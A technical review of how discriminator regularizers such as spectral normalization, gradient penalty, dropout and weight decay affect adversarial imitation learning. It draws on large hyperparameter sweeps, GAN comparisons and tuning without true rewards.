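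The first sweep, called *wide*, varied 57 settings and trained 12,083 configurations on each task. Orsini and colleagues then removed the values that clearly did badly. They dropped PPO, the only one of their four reinforcement learning algorithms that is nearly on-policy, because it needed far more experience than the others. They also dropped the smallest critics, the most extreme discount factors and a fourth reward formula, −h·e^h, whose exponential term can produce enormous values.

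The second sweep, called *main*, varied the remaining 43 settings over 25,334 configurations per task, and most of the study's conclusions come from it. It still included all seven regularizers and the option of using none. A third sweep, of 7,991 configurations per task, dealt mainly with training speed. The three sweeps trained 454,080 agents in total, and smaller experiments trained the rest of the 500,000.

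After the pruning, every agent in the main sweep learned off-policy, where reward spikes do the most damage through the critic. The ranking below may therefore not hold for PPO, which many AIL implementations still use.

### How the sweep scores a regularizer

Orsini and colleagues evaluated each policy ten times during training, each time over 50 episodes, and averaged the true returns. They rescaled the result so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. On Humanoid, a random policy earns 123 and the demonstrator 9,115, so a score of 0.53 corresponds to an average return of about 4,890.

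Because the score is averaged over all of training, it depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how well it performs. An agent scores 0.5 if it learns nothing for the first five evaluations and matches the demonstrator for the last five, or if it stays halfway between random and expert performance throughout. The table shows the size of this effect, and each entry is the score that the best 5 percent of configurations exceeded.

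| Task | Average over training, wide sweep | Average over training, main sweep | End of training, main sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| Walker2d | 0.49 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Ant | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Pen | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Door | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Hammer | 0.34 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| Door, human data | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
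| Hammer, human data | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

On Humanoid, good configurations in the main sweep ended at 0.87, near the demonstrator's level, but averaged only 0.53 over training because they learned slowly. A regularizer that slows learning therefore scores lower even if it doesn't harm the final policy.

To compare regularizers, Orsini and colleagues reported the 95th percentile of the scores from all configurations that used each one. The chance that 13 random configurations all score below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent. The 95th percentile therefore approximates the best score a researcher would get by choosing a regularizer and trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

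Eight options shared the 25,334 configurations, so each had about 3,170 per task, a large sample for estimating a percentile. The bar for weight decay on Humanoid, for example, is roughly the score of the 158th best of 3,170 agents. The standard error of a bar averaged over all ten tasks is about 0.005, based on a rough calculation from the published score distributions, so even a small gap between two averaged bars is unlikely to be due to chance.

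A second measure is based on the best 5 percent of all configurations on a task, about 1,270 agents. It is the share of these agents that used a given option, divided by that option's share of the whole sweep, which is one eighth. If a quarter of the best agents used spectral normalization, its ratio would be 2, twice what chance would predict. The highest possible ratio is 8.

Both measures describe the top of the distribution, but failures are far more common than successes on the hard tasks. Nine out of ten Humanoid configurations in the main sweep averaged below 0.29. A regularizer could make such failures much rarer without changing the 95th percentile, and that would matter a great deal for training stability. The conference version of the study includes the raw results and an analysis notebook, so anyone can compute the failure rates.

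### The ranking

Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay tied slightly behind it, and Mixup came next. Orsini and colleagues group PUGAIL, the entropy bonus and no regularizer together, visibly behind the rest, and do not rank these three against each other in the text.

| Option | Place in the main sweep | Combinations of strength settings | Configurations per combination and task |
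|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | First | 1 | 3,170 |
| Gradient penalty | Close behind | 6 | 530 |
| Dropout | Close behind | 12 | 260 |
| Weight decay | Close behind | 5 | 630 |
| Mixup | Middle | 3 | 1,060 |
| PUGAIL | Lowest group | 9 | 350 |
| Entropy bonus | Lowest group | 7 | 450 |
| None | Lowest group | 1 | 3,170 |

Dropout and weight decay performed equally well, which surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen either used in AIL before. Both add little computation, and nearly every deep learning library includes them.

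The last two columns of the table point to a possible bias. Spectral normalization had one setting, so all 3,170 of its configurations used the same strength. Dropout had 12 combinations, and if only a few work well, most of its configurations used a poor one. Random sampling of this kind favours methods that need little tuning. Orsini and colleagues checked for this by comparing the regularizers again, each at its best strength, and the ranking did not change. Spectral normalization still came first, even though picking the best of 12 noisy results slightly inflates dropout's score and spectral normalization had only one result to pick from.

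The discriminator learning rate explains part of the gap at the bottom of the ranking. PUGAIL, the entropy bonus and the unregularized discriminator all improve markedly when it is very low, while the other options are much less sensitive to it. Since the sweep drew the learning rate at random, many configurations in the lowest group used a rate that was too high.

Regularization mattered more on the harder tasks, Humanoid and the hand tasks. This fits the earlier account of overfitting, but the sweep did not vary difficulty on its own. The tasks also differ in other respects, including how hard they are to learn from the true reward.

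The sweep tested the gradient penalty only in its WGAN-GP form, so it provides no evidence on R1 or DRAGAN. Each agent used at most one regularizer, so combinations were not tested. The sweep also left out additive input noise. Input dropout was the closest option, but it is a poor substitute.

Dropout on the inputs deletes some coordinates and only rescales the rest, whereas Gaussian noise blurs all of them. If the expert's joint angles all differ from the policy's by a hundredth of a degree, a discriminator can still detect the difference with half the joints deleted, but mostly cannot with one degree of noise on every joint. The sweep also doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the inputs with dropout, because every dropout configuration dropped at least a quarter of the hidden units as well.

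### Thirty seeds at the best settings

The sweep trained one agent per configuration and task, so a configuration could score well because of a lucky random seed. Orsini and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 30 seeds. They varied the regularizer and fixed most other settings, for all tasks, at their best values from the main sweep. The exceptions were the discriminator's learning rate and observation normalization, which they set separately for each regularizer and task because both had interacted strongly with the choice of regularizer.

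The resulting agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, with the AIRL reward and a discount factor of 0.97. Its discriminator has one hidden layer of 64 units. The agent was very competitive, which was not guaranteed, since values that each do best on average may do badly together.

Regularizers brought little or no improvement on the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), where agents without any reached excellent results. Blondé and colleagues, however, had found a gradient penalty indispensable on the same tasks. Where regularization did help, several regularizers usually performed about equally well. Spectral normalization was among the best on every task except the two with human data.

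On the harder tasks, having some suitable discriminator regularizer seems to matter more than which one it is, and the differences between them are smaller than the ranking alone might suggest. A researcher who already uses dropout has little to gain by switching to spectral normalization.

Even with "no regularizer", the discriminator in the follow-up is restrained by its small size, its very low learning rate, and training against up to three million stored transitions from past policies. In the main sweep, a single hidden layer worked best on all tasks. The follow-up shows that a well-chosen discriminator needs no additional constraint on easy tasks, but a large discriminator trained quickly on recent data might still need one.

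### Human demonstrations

The door and hammer tasks have demonstrations from both humans and a trained agent. Regularization helped more with the human demonstrations, and discriminators trained on them also did better with fewer hidden units and lower learning rates. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to a human's quirks than to those of a trained policy.

PUGAIL ranked in the lowest group in the main sweep, but it beat spectral normalization on both human tasks in the 30-seed follow-up. These results are compatible because the follow-up tuned the learning rate for each regularizer, which removed PUGAIL's main disadvantage. PUGAIL's premise that some of the policy's data should count as expert-like may also suit demonstrations that no policy can match exactly, but the study did not test this explanation.

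An exact match may be impossible for several reasons. People pause to think, so the most common recorded action in some states may be to do nothing, while the action that moves the task forward is rare. A person's next action may also depend on what happened some time ago, but the policy sees only the current state. Finally, the human operators decided for themselves when they had finished, so their recordings vary in length, while the agent must always act for exactly 200 steps.

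If an operator opens the door in 150 steps and stops, an agent that copies this perfectly still has 50 steps left in the episode, and it may spend them in states that no demonstration covers. In those states p is zero, so the logit ln(p/q) of an optimal discriminator is minus infinity. The AIRL reward equals this logit, so the penalty is unlimited, whereas the reward −ln(1 − D) is zero.

In the sweep, the AIRL reward did best with demonstrations from trained agents, and −ln(1 − D) did best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues explain this difference by what the policy minimizes under each reward when the discriminator is optimal. With −ln(1 − D), the policy minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its data and the expert's, a measure of difference that cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. With the AIRL reward, it minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from policy to expert, which becomes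 infinite if the policy does something the expert never does.

Showing the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped with agent-made demonstrations, but with human ones it was better to leave the actions out. Orsini and colleagues again suspect that the mismatch in length is the cause, since a policy that makes the same movement at a different speed passes through similar states but needs different actions.

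Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are weak evidence for general claims about human data. The findings cover only two tasks, which use the same simulated hand and come from the same collection of recordings. The human demonstrations also differ from the agent's in several ways, including quality. The scores used for normalization give the human demonstrator 796 on the door task, against 2,882 for the trained agent, and 3,071 against 12,794 on the hammer task. On a scale where the trained agent scores 1, the humans score 0.29 and 0.26. Some hammer recordings have such low returns that Orsini and colleagues suspect they are failed attempts. The need for stronger regularization could therefore come from the poor quality of the demonstrations rather than their human source.

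The score is harder to interpret on these tasks. In the main sweep, where the demonstrator scores 1, the best agent trained on human hammer data finished at 5.55. On the door task the best finished at 3.73, a return of about 3,120, which is higher than the trained agent's. An agent that scores five times as high as its demonstrator is not behaving like its demonstrator. A regularizer can therefore rank highly here by letting the policy depart from the data in a way that happens to increase the hidden reward. PUGAIL's lead might come from this or from better imitation, and the true return doesn't show which.

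Two additional sets of demonstrations would help show whether the human demonstrations needed strong regularization because of their quality or because of the mismatch in length. One set would come from a trained agent weakened until it scores no better than the human operators. If this set also needed strong regularization, the cause would be quality. The other set would come from human operators required to continue for exactly 200 steps, and the mismatch in length would be the cause if strong regularization were no longer needed.

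### The same question for image generators

Spectral normalization had already performed best in a similar study of generative adversarial networks. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019) trained image generators on photographs of celebrities and bedrooms. They held the loss and architecture fixed and compared the gradient penalty, the DRAGAN penalty, spectral normalization, a penalty on squared weights, and two methods that normalize the network's activations (batch and layer normalization).

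They tested each method with 24 combinations of settings drawn from earlier papers, then searched for better ones with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's internal features for generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

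Like the imitation sweep, the study reports the best 5 percent of models. It also estimates how good a result a researcher can expect after trying a given number of settings, by simulating that search 1,000 times. In one comparison, the gradient penalty needed at least six tries to bring the FID below 100, while spectral normalization reached a lower value in two. Kurach and colleagues found that the penalty could improve the images but did not stabilize training and was hard to balance against the rest of the loss. Batch normalization in the discriminator made results worse.

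They recommend spectral normalization as the default when the computing budget is small, and adding a gradient penalty when it is larger. The combination clearly beat an unregularized discriminator, but its improvement over spectral normalization alone was modest for the extra computing it took. The imitation sweep did not test combinations of regularizers.

Both studies rank spectral normalization first, and their agreement is informative because the discriminators do different jobs. An image generator learns by differentiating through the discriminator, so the discriminator's gradient affects it directly. An imitation policy receives only a numerical reward for each step, and the environment determines how its actions lead to the next state. Part of spectral normalization's advantage for image generators is that it has no strength to tune, but in imitation learning it still ranked first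 when every other regularizer was set to its best strength.

Weight decay matched the gradient penalty in imitation learning, but Kurach and colleagues do not recommend the squared-weight penalty for images. Differences in setup could explain this. Kurach and colleagues penalized the weights through the loss, while Orsini and colleagues used decoupled weight decay. The image discriminators were also deep convolutional networks, while those in the imitation sweep had one to three hidden layers. Kurach and colleagues note from earlier work that regularization is not essential for smaller image networks, which resembles the result on the four easy imitation tasks.

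### Whole algorithms at an equal tuning budget

In the 2023 version of *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Kai Arulkumaran and Dan Ogawa Lillrank compared six imitation algorithms and behavioural cloning. Each algorithm got 30 rounds of Bayesian optimization for each amount of data (5, 10 or 25 complete demonstrations). They chose the settings with the best worst-case result across four tasks, then trained ten seeds with those settings. All the algorithms except behavioural cloning used SAC.

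Their version of GAIL could use nearly every option in the sweep: gradient penalty, spectral normalization, dropout, weight decay, the entropy bonus, and mixup or PUGAIL as the loss. Two of the methods it was compared with, AdRIL and PWIL, have no discriminator network to regularize. AdRIL gives a fixed positive reward for expert data, zero reward for the current policy's data, and a negative reward for data from older policies. PWIL bases its reward on the distance between the agent's state-action pairs and the expert's. The table gives the true returns.

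| Demonstrations | Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | GAIL | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| 5 | AdRIL | 1,192 | 37 | 3,584 | 169 |
| 5 | PWIL | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
| 5 | Behavioural cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| 25 | GAIL | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |
| 25 | AdRIL | 5,246 | 11,244 | 3,580 | 4,963 |
| 25 | PWIL | 5,040 | 10,786 | 3,418 | 3,855 |
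| 25 | Behavioural cloning | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |

With five demonstrations, GAIL has a large lead on Ant and Walker2d. With 25, AdRIL nearly catches up, and behavioural cloning comes close on three of the four tasks. So a discriminator with access to the usual regularizers is worth its complexity mainly when demonstrations are scarce.

The comparison cannot show which regularizer produced the results. Thirty trials can find a working combination of as many as 18 settings, but they cannot separate the settings' individual effects, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank do not report results by regularizer. The tasks are also the four on which Orsini and colleagues saw little or no benefit from regularization. The demonstrations are complete, so five of them supply up to 5,000 state-action pairs, about nine times as many as the sweep's discriminators received on the same tasks.

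Arulkumaran and Lillrank list the importance of discriminator regularization among the sweep's main lessons, but they also write that the results overturned theoretical claims about that importance. These two summaries are hard to reconcile. The sweep supports a narrower conclusion, that explicit regularization helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks, while a carefully tuned agent could do without it on the other four tasks.

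Arulkumaran and Lillrank found that three of the algorithms they tested, DRIL, GMMIL and RED, did not work reliably once converted to off-policy learning. The learned reward still rose during the failed runs, as it would in a successful one, so they conclude that a rising learned reward does not predict successful imitation. Like Orsini and colleagues, they selected settings by the true return. Someone with only demonstrations cannot measure the true return and would have to choose the regularizer, learning rate and normalization some other way.

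## Sensitivity to strength, learning rate and input scaling

Spectral normalization was the only regularizer in the sweep with no strength to choose. The others had one or two settings each, and Orsini and colleagues reported which values did best in the main sweep.

| Regularizer | Setting | Values tried | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Weight λ | 0.1, 1, 10 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | Target slope k | 0, 1 | 0 overall, 1 on most tasks |
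| Weight decay | Rate λ | 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 | 10 |
| Dropout | Share of inputs | 0, 25, 50, 75% | 50% |
| Dropout | Share of hidden units | 25, 50, 75% | 75% |
| Mixup | Beta parameter α | 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | Weight λ | 0.0003 to 0.3 | About 0.03 |
| PUGAIL | Assumed share η | 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| PUGAIL | Clipping threshold β | 0, 0.7, ∞ | ∞ overall |

The best values for hidden-unit dropout, mixup and PUGAIL's η are the largest tried, so larger values might do better. Spectral normalization might also improve with a cap other than 1.

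The dropout rates are high: in a discriminator with 64 hidden units, each update uses on average half of the inputs and 16 of the units. The best-performing entropy bonus is so weak that it barely restrains the logit. A weight of 0.3 would restrain it much more, but performed worse. The weakness of the best bonus may explain why the entropy bonus ranked alongside no regularizer.

Reporting a single best value can also hide that opposite settings work best on different tasks. PUGAIL did much better without clipping on the hand tasks, but better with clipping on locomotion.

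### How precise the best values are

The main ranking's bias towards methods with few settings could have been large. If only one of dropout's 12 combinations worked well, it would account for about 264 of dropout's 3,170 configurations on a task, but for nearly all of the 158 agents in dropout's top 5%. Dropout's 95th percentile would then be only about the 40th percentile of the good combination.

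Orsini and colleagues' check at the best strengths removes this handicap, but it relies on much smaller samples, about 530 configurations per task for each gradient-penalty combination and 260 for each dropout combination. The rough standard error given earlier, averaged over ten tasks, was 0.005 for a whole regularizer. The same calculation gives about 0.013 for one gradient-penalty combination and 0.02 for one dropout combination. If all 12 dropout combinations were equally good, chance alone would put the best-scoring one about 0.03 above their average. On Humanoid alone, the standard error for one dropout combination is about 0.08. The sweep can therefore rule out a very bad strength, but a gap of a few hundredths between neighbouring dropout settings is only weak evidence that one is better.

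### The target slope of the gradient penalty

A target of k = 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but k = 0 was much better on the hammer task with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues list 0 as the best value overall, which can happen when scores are averaged over tasks. For example, if k = 0 scores 0.02 lower than k = 1 on nine tasks and 0.3 higher on the tenth, its average is still 0.012 higher. The hammer task with human demonstrations has a particularly large effect on the average because its scores can go far above 1.

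The effect of λ also differs between the two targets. Suppose the cart is at 0.5 metres in all of the policy data and at 1 metre in all of the expert data, and the logit is a straight line that crosses zero halfway between those positions. The table gives the slope that minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus the penalty on the logit.

| Weight λ | Slope per metre with k = 0 | Slope per metre with k = 1 |
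|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

With k = 0, a tenfold increase in λ cuts the slope by a factor of about nine or ten, so λ needs careful tuning. With k = 1, the slope stays near the target, and λ only determines how close it is. A real discriminator has many inputs and may be nonlinear, but the same effects apply.

This may explain the result on the human hammer task. If human demonstrations need stronger regularization, k = 0 lets the penalty flatten the discriminator below a slope of 1, while k = 1 pushes the slope back up. Orsini and colleagues do not test this explanation. Blondé and colleagues also search over λ at both values of k, but they hold the other settings fixed.

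### Slow learning as a regularizer

The three options that depended on a low discriminator learning rate (PUGAIL, the entropy bonus and no regularizer) did best at 10⁻⁶. The policy and critic learned best at rates between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, 100 to 300 times higher. Because 10⁻⁶ was the lowest rate in the main sweep, Orsini and colleagues ran another sweep with lower rates, which did no better. They recommend 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the other regularizers.

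Adam rescales the gradients, so one update moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate. In a discriminator with 64 hidden units, the output weights start with a standard deviation of 0.125. Moving a weight by that much takes at least 125,000 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶, about 4,200 at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and about 420 at 3 × 10⁻⁴. In the main sweep, the discriminator made an average of one update per environment step, so at the lowest rate the policy has a long time to improve before the discriminator can become steep.

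Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate takes the place of regularization inside the network, since PUGAIL and the entropy bonus change only the loss. But a gradient penalty is also a term in the loss, and it tolerated higher learning rates. A better distinction may be whether a method restrains the discriminator's slope between the expert's data and the policy's. The five less sensitive methods all do so, directly or indirectly, but PUGAIL and the entropy bonus do not.

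A low learning rate makes the discriminator steepen more slowly but doesn't limit how steep it can eventually get. Its effect therefore depends on the length of training and on how quickly the policy improves. It may also help the critic, since the reward the critic is fitting changes more slowly. But the discriminator also corrects its errors more slowly. If the cart finds a false reward at the wall, a discriminator with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may keep giving that reward for a long time, much as a frozen reward function would.

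This interaction matters for any experiment that compares regularizers at one learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, a normal rate for the policy, an unregularized discriminator would look worse than it needs to. At 10⁻⁶, regularization might show no benefit, because slow learning would already provide that benefit. Even in the main sweep, only one in six unregularized configurations drew the best rate.

### Does imitation need unusually strong weight decay?

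Orsini and colleagues note that the best decay rate, λ = 10, is far larger than usual in supervised learning. TorchOpt, a library of optimizers, defaults to 0.01. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried only 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for behavioural cloning in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021).

These numbers are hard to compare without the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer from Optax, which, according to its current documentation, multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as PyTorch does. The original AdamW paper multiplies the decay by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base rate. MosaicML's *DecoupledAdamW* also leaves out the base rate, and its default decay is 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.01 in PyTorch. At a learning rate of 0.001, these two defaults shrink the weights equally fast.

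The table assumes that the 2021 version of Optax followed the same rule as the current one.

| Setting | Learning rate | λ | Shrinkage per step | Steps to halve a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchOpt's default | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 69,000 |
| Best λ, recommended rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,300 |
| Best λ, lowest rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 69,000 |
| Weakest λ, lowest rate | 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 million |

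λ = 10 is 1,000 times TorchOpt's default, but it shrinks the weights only 30 times as fast at the recommended learning rate, and no faster at the lowest learning rate. Much of the increase in λ compensates for the discriminator's low learning rate.

λ also affects how large the weights can eventually become, so the shrinkage per step doesn't fully describe its effect. Decay alone sets no fixed limit, but Adam's rescaling of the gradient creates a rough one. If the rescaled gradient is at most about 1, a weight stops growing when λ times its size reaches 1, so its limit is about 1/λ regardless of the learning rate. With λ = 10 the limit is 0.1, and with λ = 0.01 it is 100, which hardly constrains the weights.

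For a ReLU discriminator with one hidden layer of 64 units, a limit of 0.1 on every weight keeps the logit's slope along any one input coordinate below about 64 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. The claim of unusually strong decay therefore holds in the sense that the decay acts much like an explicit limit on the slope, if training lasts long enough for the weights to settle.

This may also explain why weight decay worked across a range of learning rates. At high rates the weights shrink quickly towards a low limit, and at low rates the slow learning itself provides most of the regularization.

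The small number of demonstrations may also explain the large λ. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that AdamW's weights are a moving average of about the last 1/(aλ) updates, where a is the learning rate. Wang and Aitchison found that the best length for this average, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, so smaller datasets need stronger decay.

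With about 550 expert pairs and 256 per batch, the discriminator goes through the demonstrations about once every two updates. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 10, the average covers 3,300 updates, or roughly 1,550 passes. For a dataset 100 times as large, the same number of passes would require λ = 0.1, a much more typical value. The comparison is loose because the discriminator also trains on the policy's data, which keep growing and changing.

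The sweep did not include any λ below 0.3, so it doesn't show how badly an ordinary value would have done.

### Input scaling changes the strength

Observation normalization rescales each coordinate of the state to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Orsini and colleagues compared three options. The *fixed* version computes the mean and standard deviation from the demonstrations, the *online* version computes them from everything the policy has observed so far, and the third option leaves the observations unchanged. They found that normalization often affected performance more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. It could help or hurt, depending on the task, and on some tasks, such as Ant, its effect depended strongly on the regularizer.

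Orsini and colleagues do not explain this interaction. A likely cause, judging from the formulas, is that normalization changes the units in which a regularizer limits the slope, as measuring the cart's position in centimetres would.

The cart also shows how large the effect can be. The expert's data all lie at 1 metre, so their standard deviation is zero and the implementation divides by 0.001 instead. The untrained policy's positions are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.144 metres. Spectral normalization caps the logit's slope at 1 per unit in all three cases.

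| Normalization | Half a metre in the network's units | Largest slope per metre | Largest logit difference over half a metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Online, at the start | 3.5 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Fixed | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The same regularizer is strict without normalization and has almost no effect with fixed normalization. Benchmark demonstrations vary more than the cart's, but a joint that the expert hardly moves would cause a milder form of this problem. With online normalization, the limit in metres also changes as the policy visits new positions, even though the regularizer's setting stays the same.

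A gradient penalty and weight decay are sensitive to the units of the inputs in the same way. The protection that a low learning rate provides also depends on these units, because a given change in a weight alters the logit more when the input is larger. Mixup should depend less on them, since it sets targets for the discriminator's output rather than its slope.

Normalization also rescales the inputs of the policy and the critic, so some of the interaction could come from those networks. An experiment could separate the causes by normalizing only the discriminator's inputs and adjusting the regularizer to keep the same slope limit in the original units. If the interaction disappeared, the change of units would have caused it. Until someone runs that test, a strength found with one kind of normalization is a poor guide to the right strength with another.

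### Tuning without the true return

All of these best values come from comparing true returns, which a researcher with only demonstrations cannot measure. Tuning on the true reward is still common. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) used an automatic search to choose each algorithm's settings by the environment's reward. *SynIL* (2026), which learns from imperfect demonstrations, adjusted one setting by hand to maximize the correlation with the true reward.

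Hussenot and colleagues tested what happens when the true return is off limits. They trained 500 agents for each of three algorithms (behavioural cloning, AIL and PWIL) on each of nine tasks. They then simulated 100 researchers per case, each of whom tried 25 random configurations and picked one using a measure that doesn't require the true reward. The candidates were:

- **State divergence**, the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations. It measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other.
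- **Action error**, the average squared difference between the agent's action and the expert's in the demonstrated states.
- **Random network distillation**, in which one network learns to predict the output of another, random network on the expert's data. A large prediction error suggests that the agent has reached unfamiliar states.
- **Imitation return**, the total learned reward in an episode.

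State divergence worked best for all three algorithms. Using it to choose both the algorithm and its settings gave an average return similar to the demonstrator's on both the locomotion and the hand tasks. Comparing the agent with held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, so it may be better to train on all of them. Using state divergence to choose the best checkpoint within a run almost always helped further, unless the task was already nearly solved.

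On the hand tasks, however, each algorithm did considerably worse when tuned with these measures than when tuned on the true return. Published results for AIL may therefore overstate what a user without a reward function can achieve.

Imitation return, the return under the learned reward, was a poor guide for choosing hyperparameters in AIL. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the changing reward, which makes values from different runs hard to compare. Imitation return would be especially misleading for choosing a regularizer's strength. With the reward −ln(1 − D), a perfect imitator facing an optimal discriminator earns 0.69 per step, or 693 over 1,000 steps. A worse policy whose discriminator wrongly outputs D = 0.9 earns about 2,300 over the same 1,000 steps, so choosing the higher imitation return would select the worse policy.

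Another option is to tune on a similar task whose reward is known. Hussenot and colleagues chose the settings by true return on one task and used them on another. The table gives the AIL agents' scores on the second task, on the same scale as in the sweep.

| Settings chosen on | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Door | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
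| Hopper | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Door | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

HalfCheetah works with settings chosen on almost any task, but Humanoid does well only with settings chosen on Humanoid, which scored 1.10. Settings from the other eight tasks scored at most 0.31 on it. Tuning on several tasks improved the transfer, but choosing settings by state divergence on the target task still worked better.

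These results probably overstate how fragile AIL is with a good regularizer. The discriminator in this study had two hidden layers of 256 units, and its only explicit regularizer was an entropy bonus of at most 0.01. The discriminator's learning rate ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, so many runs combined a weak regularizer with a learning rate too high for it. The policy's settings, the reward formula and the normalization also varied, so the table doesn't show how much the discriminator contributed to the failures. For someone who can't measure the true return, a regularizer that works across a wide range of learning rates may be more useful than one with a slightly higher best score.

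Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score for whether a setting needs retuning on a new task. They rank the setting's values on each task, find how far each value's rank varies between tasks, divide by the largest possible variation, and average over the values. Suppose λ = 1 is always the best weight for a gradient penalty, while 0.1 and 10 swap second and third place. After division, the three variations are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is 0.33. A score near 0 means that the old value will probably still work. They applied the method to Atari-playing agents, but the same score could be calculated for each regularizer from the raw results of the imitation sweep.

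State divergence requires a distance between states, which is harder to define for camera images. Hussenot and colleagues used only demonstrations from trained agents and leave imperfect demonstrations as an open problem. With human data, state divergence would at least not reward an agent for scoring five times as high as its demonstrator by behaving differently.

It also requires running the policy, which is expensive on a real robot. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks checkpoints of cloned policies using only held-out successful recordings. It ignores differences between predicted and recorded actions that are no larger than the variation among recorded actions in similar states. It also gives less weight to predictions that follow a large error, because the robot might never have reached those later states.

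On eight simulated tasks, the rank correlation between this score and the true success rate was 0.83. For plain action error it was −0.22, so the checkpoints that copied the expert's actions most closely tended to succeed slightly less often. The score's correlation also depended on the method's own settings, averaging 0.80 across three kinds of recordings with settings tuned for each task and 0.69 with shared settings. Such a method is less useful during AIL training, which involves running the policy anyway, so state divergence can be computed from those episodes with little extra work.

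## Fixed-configuration ablations that found the gradient penalty indispensable

Orsini and colleagues evaluated each regularizer across thousands of combinations of the other settings. Blondé and colleagues instead fixed the settings of one off-policy algorithm and switched individual components on and off. Without a gradient penalty, their agents learned almost nothing, even on tasks where Orsini and colleagues later trained excellent agents with no regularizer.

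### The agent and its tasks

*Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2019) combined GAIL with DDPG, an off-policy method with a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in a given state. The resulting algorithm, SAM, already had the WGAN-GP penalty in its discriminator loss. For the ablations, Blondé and colleagues added target policy smoothing and a second critic, both from TD3, a successor to DDPG. The second critic let the training target use the lower of two value estimates. The agents also used the absorbing-state remedy and the reward −ln(1 − D).

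The six tasks involve controlling simulated robots. In the easiest, InvertedDoublePendulum, a cart balances two jointed poles. Blondé and colleagues trained their experts with PPO, and the table lists those experts' returns next to those in the sweep.

| Task | State coordinates | Action coordinates | Expert's return | Expert's return in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 11 | 1 | 9,340 | Not used |
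| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 4,112 | 2,798 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 6,046 | 4,118 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 7,613 | 8,770 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 6,689 | 5,637 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 9,175 | 9,115 |

"Expert level" therefore means different things in the two studies. An agent that matched the sweep's Hopper expert would earn 68 percent of what Blondé and colleagues' expert earned.

Humanoid appears only in the on-policy experiment. According to Orsini and colleagues, the off-policy tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and the pendulum. The off-policy ablations therefore omit the locomotion task on which regularization helped most in the sweep.

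Each run used 16 parallel workers, which acted in separate copies of the environment and averaged their gradients before every update. Blondé and colleagues ran each experiment with five base seeds and count this as 80 effective seeds. But the 16 workers in a run share one set of networks, so each experiment has only five independent training runs.

Runs stopped after 12 or 48 hours rather than after a fixed number of steps. A gradient penalty slows down every discriminator update, so the agents that used it completed fewer updates in the same time. Any advantage they show comes despite those fewer updates.

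### Removing the penalty

| Discriminator | Result with the off-policy agent |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Almost no return |
| Spectral normalization | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalization and label smoothing | Considerably better, but far from the expert |
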